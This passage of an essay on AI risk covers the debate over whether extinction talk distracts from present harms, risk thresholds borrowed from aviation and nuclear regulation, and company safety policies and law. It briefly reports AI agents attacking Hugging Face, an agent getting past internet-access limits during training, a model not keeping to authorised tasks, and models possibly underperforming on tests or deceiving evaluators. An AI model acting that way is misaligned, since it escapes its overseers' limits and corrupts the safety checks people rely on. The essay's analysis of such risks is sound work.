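Even if the case for caution doesn't depend on the far future, critics can still object to how much attention extinction gets. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously. But they complain that people who praise AI as humanity's saviour and people who fear it as an existential threat both fail to address questions of responsibility. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru goes further and sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who themselves invest heavily in AI companies.

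*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the fear of extinction comes mainly from wealthy countries, while present harms such as misinformation may do far more damage in poorer ones. If so, in Hansson's terms, the people who decide which risks matter are different from the people exposed to them.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, reconstruct the objection from newspapers, blogs and interviews. Its first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects:

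- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

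For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the rise and the worry about extinction. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually downplayed the risks. Companies still respond to current embarrassments, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

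They conclude that the objection is largely unsupported, although they admit some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Their replies work well against the claim that talk of extinction *caused* the four effects, but are weaker against the charge of distraction. The governor's signature doesn't show how many more bills on present harms California would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

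Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test how headlines about AI affect public opinion. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

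This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply drive out the other. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. These are limited, so even if people can worry about two things at once, a regulator with ten inspectors can't send them all to two places.

Experts, at least, don't seem to fall into two camps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

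Much of the quarrel mixes up how serious a risk is with what people gain by talking about it. The two are hard to separate completely, because choosing which risks to measure is partly political. Still, an executive might warn of extinction because he wants rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Critics who showed this would have a reason to examine his proposals closely, but they wouldn't have shown that extinction is any less likely. A sincere and accurate warning can also lead to bad laws, so people who take the danger seriously still have to ask who benefits from their warnings.

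### What ethicists can say about AI that doesn't exist yet

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar accepts that nobody can reliably predict how AI will change the world. To say something useful about future systems, he wants ethicists to make conditional claims about which harms and benefits would become more likely if AI gained a certain ability and people used it in a society much like ours.

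His example is AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users. Large technology companies already control the platforms on which many people shop and communicate, so capable agents would probably concentrate power further. The purpose of the example is to identify a danger early enough for designers and legislators to act, not to predict that agents will become capable or that the companies will win.

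Lazar thinks this kind of work has already succeeded. Researchers warned early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and he credits them with keeping the damage smaller than one might have feared. If so, one of the best-known "present harms" was once a concern about the future, and people reduced it by acting early.

Lazar limits the method to what he calls the *technological horizon*, the range of possible futures that we can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. AI that transforms every part of society falls within this horizon if it resembles today's systems and if the rest of the world still looks familiar when it arrives. Lazar thinks both are likely, but he accepts that experts disagree. Where detailed forecasts are impossible, ethicists can still examine a company's plans. For example, a company may promise a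 safe superintelligence without explaining how citizens would keep control of it. Lazar argues that such a machine could end democratic self-government even if it hurt nobody.

Conditional claims are easier to defend than unconditional predictions, and they can help a developer identify what to guard against. But they don't provide the probabilities that Shulman and Thornley need, so they aren't enough to determine how much to spend. Lazar also says that such claims can't plausibly add to hype, which seems too optimistic, because journalists and investors easily forget the conditions.

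### How present harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) doubts that present harms and existential risks are separate subjects. The accumulative risks that Vredenburgh takes from her work begin with familiar harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that these harms could weaken societies so much that a shock they would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

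Suppose the world suffers two severe shocks per century. If the world is in good condition, each shock has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse, so the risk is about 0.2% per century. Now suppose AI has left people unable to agree on basic facts and has made banks and hospitals dependent on software that often fails. If this raises the chance per shock to 2%, the risk per century rises to about 4%, even though no AI system tried to harm anyone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that AI systems already in use can make other existential risks worse.

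If this is right, some work on present harms is also work to prevent extinction, and the two groups of researchers compete less than they think. But it is hard to show that the damage accumulates, because societies also repair their institutions and learn from failures. A collapse also has to be very deep to be permanent. Kasirzadeh describes a possible route to catastrophe, but nobody knows how close the world is to the point where a moderate shock would cause one.

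The hypothesis also covers some harms better than others. A failing electricity grid could plausibly contribute to a collapse of civilisation, but a biased hiring program probably couldn't contribute much. A woman rejected because of that bias has still been wronged, and here too we can defend her without appealing to the fate of civilisation.

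## How much risk from AI is acceptable, and who decides?

Nobody can make an aircraft or a nuclear reactor perfectly safe, so regulators in both industries have had to decide how much danger to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collect the regulators' limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, for example, a fault that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of flight.

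### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The aviation figure goes back to accident records, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. Aircraft were having about 40 accidents per 10 million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted to improve on those four accidents, so they aimed for fewer than one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance among them:

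10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A fault this rare counts as "extremely improbable". According to Sassofia (2024), a training firm, that means engineers don't expect it to happen even once in the working life of all the aircraft of one type. If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of a type for 60,000 hours each, one fault at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, but 100 such faults would cause six accidents on average. So it was sensible to set the total first and then divide it.

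The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals on the risks people already face. It wants reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of accidental death for an average person living near a plant, and the plant to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* lists about 50 accidental deaths and 200 cancer deaths a year per 100,000 people. The goals are therefore 1 in 2 million a year for early death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer death, which match the figures in Kadak's (2008) nuclear engineering lectures.

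The NRC insists that these are goals, not limits. Designers usually work with simpler targets, such as a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 a year that a reactor's core is damaged. By Hansson's count, the world's reactors have melted down about once in 1,500 reactor years, nearly seven times that rate. This comparison applies an American goal to foreign reactors, but there is at least a record to compare the goal with.

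British regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

Accident data alone can't produce any of these numbers. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators set limits by looking at risks that people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or by copying another industry's limits. Few have systematically compared costs with benefits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in different industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

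We can still apply the British limits to AI, because each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone is the probability that it happens. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 2,600 a year, almost four times the level that British regulators call unacceptable. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. This falls between the two limits, so companies would have to keep reducing the risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. The limits are lenient for this purpose, because regulators made them for single plants and often set stricter ones for accidents that kill many people at once.

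Nobody could enforce such a limit on AI at present. Engineers can calculate the probability of a one-in-a-billion fault, which they can't observe directly, from the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches with long records. An AI model has no parts with such records. Koessler and colleagues add that there is little data from past incidents and that even experts understand poorly why AI systems fail. They also say the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them.

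Aviation regulators sometimes do without probabilities. Emergency evacuations differ so much that the US Federal Aviation Administration sees no way to calculate how likely the equipment is to fail in one, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead (*System Design and Analysis*, 2024). AI regulators could do something similar, though they have much less experience of which features work.

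### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote the blog post *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defines a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

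For someone who expects to live another 40 years, a 2% chance of dying now reduces life expectancy by almost ten months. Some people would accept that risk to find out what came before the Big Bang, and many wouldn't. Aaronson can accept it only for himself, not for the other eight billion people, among whom the expected number of deaths would be 160 million.

Häggström discusses the Faust parameter as a limit on the risk from continued AI development. He doesn't state his own, but he warns against using it for each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6, and for every new model from the other companies, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. With 35 independent releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

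1 − 0.98³⁵ = 0.51.

This is a good objection to a limit of 2% per release, but Aaronson described a single bargain. If his 2% had to cover all 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

Aaronson also distinguishes the risk he would accept from the risk he thinks there is, although both figures are about 2%. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gives a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it will play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". In a later post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI, he admits a failure of foresight and says the least he can do is update his views. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25%, according to Häggström.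 Anyone who shared both Amodei's estimate and Aaronson's limit would have to oppose further development.

### Are the releases independent?

Probably not, because companies train their models in similar ways and may all be making the same mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that today's safety methods are badly flawed, in which case each release has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the methods are sound, no release does any harm. The first release then carries a risk of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, as before. But the risk from all 35 is

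0.2 × (1 − 0.9³⁵) = 0.195,

or about 20% instead of 51%. Each harmless release is also evidence that the methods are sound. After ten of them, the chance that they are flawed has dropped to 8%, and the next release carries a risk of only 0.8%.

However, after this good record, a company with a 2% limit could release a much more powerful model or spend less on safeguards, bringing the risk back up to 2%. If every release carries a 2% risk given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving all 35 is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, whether or not they share a common flaw. The 51% total risk therefore depends less on whether the risks are independent than on whether companies take the full 2% risk each time.

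The best reason to think 51% is too high is that many releases are small updates to an existing model and should be far below any such limit. But a record of safe releases offers little reassurance if the next model can do things that none of the earlier ones could.

### When is a risk too small to investigate?

A limit on risk is useful only if someone has investigated the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today.

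Price compares this with medicine and law. Emergency room doctors send many healthy people for tests because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Courts worry more about the opposite error, convicting an innocent person, so they put the burden of proof on the prosecution. When extinction is possible, Price thinks the heavier burden should fall on those who want to dismiss the warning. They must ask whether they are as sure as they need to be when everyone's life is at stake.

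His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first agreed to recommend a delay. After a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, the managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in 1 of 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The Shuttle programme lost two spacecraft in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer.

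Price also offers the rate of serious airline accidents as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights.

A 1 in 10 million chance that AI kills all eight billion people is a much better reason to investigate the danger than to stop development. It amounts to 800 expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI could prevent 1% of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a delay that removed the whole risk would be expected to save more lives than it lost if the risk were above about 1 in 13,000. Whether to stop therefore depends heavily on what would be lost by stopping. Researching the danger sacrifices far less, so even a very small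 risk can justify it. Price could reply that this distinction hardly matters here, because the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far higher than 1 in 10 million.

### What do the companies promise?

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable, but they left themselves free to choose how to define them. Most have set *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which a company must add safeguards.

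OpenAI's policy defines a "High" capability as one that significantly increases existing dangers of severe harm, and a "Critical" one as presenting a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger. It doesn't attach a probability to either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore gives the policy 0% on the criterion of expressing risk tolerance fully in numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use for the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon. The phrase names the right danger, but people could disagree about whether a model's help counts as meaningful.

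Companies have a good reason to base thresholds on capabilities. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a certain type of computer system much more easily than they can estimate how many people would suffer as a result. Koessler and colleagues accept this, but they want companies to decide first how much risk is tolerable and then use that figure to help set the capability thresholds.

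Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. If 20 groups a year would attempt one with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. Biologists would then estimate how much help would have that effect, and testers would check whether the model can provide it. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small change, and a company would be tempted to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues therefore think such figures should inform decisions but not yet settle them. A company that went through this exercise would still have to reveal how much danger it was willing to impose on other people.

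Many developers also judge a model by how much it adds to existing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that total risk can rise unnoticed this way, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. For example, if every release may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already on the market, the danger can grow almost sevenfold in 20 releases. European transport regulators are stricter and require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

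A test may fail to reveal what a model can do. Häggström points out that users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, and that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately do badly on a test. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a margin of safety, as in other kinds of engineering, so that a company would add safeguards well before a model reached the dangerous level. This helps with small testing errors, but not if a model hides most of its abilities.

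### Thresholds and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's policy allows the release of models that reach its highest threshold for dangerous abilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. If these safeguards work, the release may have been reasonable, since the policy is meant to match dangerous abilities with strong protection. But people outside the company can't tell how much risk remains, because OpenAI has never stated how much would be too much.

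After its agents attacked Hugging Face that year, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI paused again in September because an agent had got past the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

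These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. OpenAI also gave something up by making them, so they were probably not only for show. But OpenAI decided by itself when the danger was too great, and it can resume without anyone else's approval.

Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The best defence of the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build the most powerful model. That could be true, but a close competitor doesn't make Anthropic's own model any safer, and the people exposed to it lose a protection they had been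 promised.

Even a company that has to satisfy itself that a model is safe may accept weak evidence. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. Häggström compares this with the first nuclear test, which also went ahead on a "probably not". Such a conclusion wouldn't meet the burden of proof he places on developers.

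### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into categories. It prohibits some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software for hiring. Most other systems face light duties or none. Koessler and colleagues point out that the boundaries between these categories aren't stated as a probability and severity of harm. A provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for an acceptable level.

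Frontier models come under separate rules. The Act treats a general-purpose model as posing *systemic risk* if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a very rough guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to find models that deserve a closer look.

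A July 2026 change to the law also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| | Who must show that the risk is acceptable? | Do exposed people have a say? |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plant | The operator, to a regulator | Indirectly, through Parliament |
| OpenAI's policy | OpenAI, to itself | No |
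| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic, to itself, with an exception for close races | No |
| EU AI Act | The developer, subject to checks by regulators | Indirectly, through elected lawmakers |

A British nuclear operator must prepare a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough to run. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask AI developers for the same. The developer would have to state its assumptions, and a regulator could reject the argument without proving that the model was dangerous. But if the evidence consists mainly of tests that a model could pass by deception, the safety case is no more reliable than those tests. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

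### Companies, regulators or voters?

Companies have a real claim to some discretion because their staff know the models best and can stop a training run the same day, whereas a government agency might need months. Aaronson adds that nobody authorised the inventors of the printing press or the car either, and that governments can restrict a popular technology only by force or strong social pressure. In his favourite example, nuclear power, he argues that activists in the 1970s and 1980s who thought they were protecting the world made reactors slow and expensive to build, which led utilities to burn more coal, oil and gas and so contributed to climate change.

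If he is right about nuclear power, too much caution can do enormous harm, and the victims may never find out who caused it. But it doesn't follow that companies should decide how much risk is acceptable. When the NRC set its safety goals, it compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, so a regulator can consider what people lose when a technology is delayed. Also, printing presses and cars could not have killed everyone. And a company that profits from a release has a strong motive to overestimate the harm from delay and underestimate the danger of the release.

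An independent regulator is less exposed to this temptation and can apply the same standard to every company, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to less careful rivals. Only a regulator could limit the total risk from all releases and divide it among them, as aviation regulators divided the risk they allowed among 100 faults. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. But a regulator needs highly qualified staff and access to the models, and independence from companies isn't always enough, since NASA officials pressed for the *Challenger* launch even though NASA was a public agency.

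Technical expertise doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may know better than her neighbours how likely a reactor is to fail, but not how much danger they should accept for cheaper electricity. With AI, somebody has to weigh medical progress against the risk of extinction and decide how much future generations should count. Shipping regulators estimated how much benefit should outweigh a death from the revenue and safety record of airlines. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because many of its benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may never show up in a company's revenue.

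Voters and their representatives should decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. People can't opt out of a global catastrophe, so the closest they can come to consenting is to share in the collective decision. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, though he admits that this doesn't happen yet. He also cites polls that suggest a silent majority in Western countries favours slowing AI development. A poll is a weak form of authorisation, because people can answer it without considering what they would lose from a delay. Elections are slow, and a majority may accept a risk that a minority has good reason to refuse.

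A legislature could decide how much total risk is tolerable and how to count the harm from delay, a regulator could check whether companies stay within that limit, and the companies could choose the safeguards. The legislature could also let the regulator halt a training run at once and review the decision later, which would answer much of the worry about speed. Where nobody can estimate the risk, the regulator could require specific safeguards, as the FAA does for evacuation equipment.

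Even a good American law would leave most of the people exposed to the risk without a vote, since only about 4% of humanity lives in the United States. Häggström wants binding international agreements to follow soon after American regulation. In the meantime, lawmakers could at least decide whose deaths to count when they set a limit on risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers the population within 50 miles of a reactor for its goal on the risk to society. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may have to include harm anywhere in the world.
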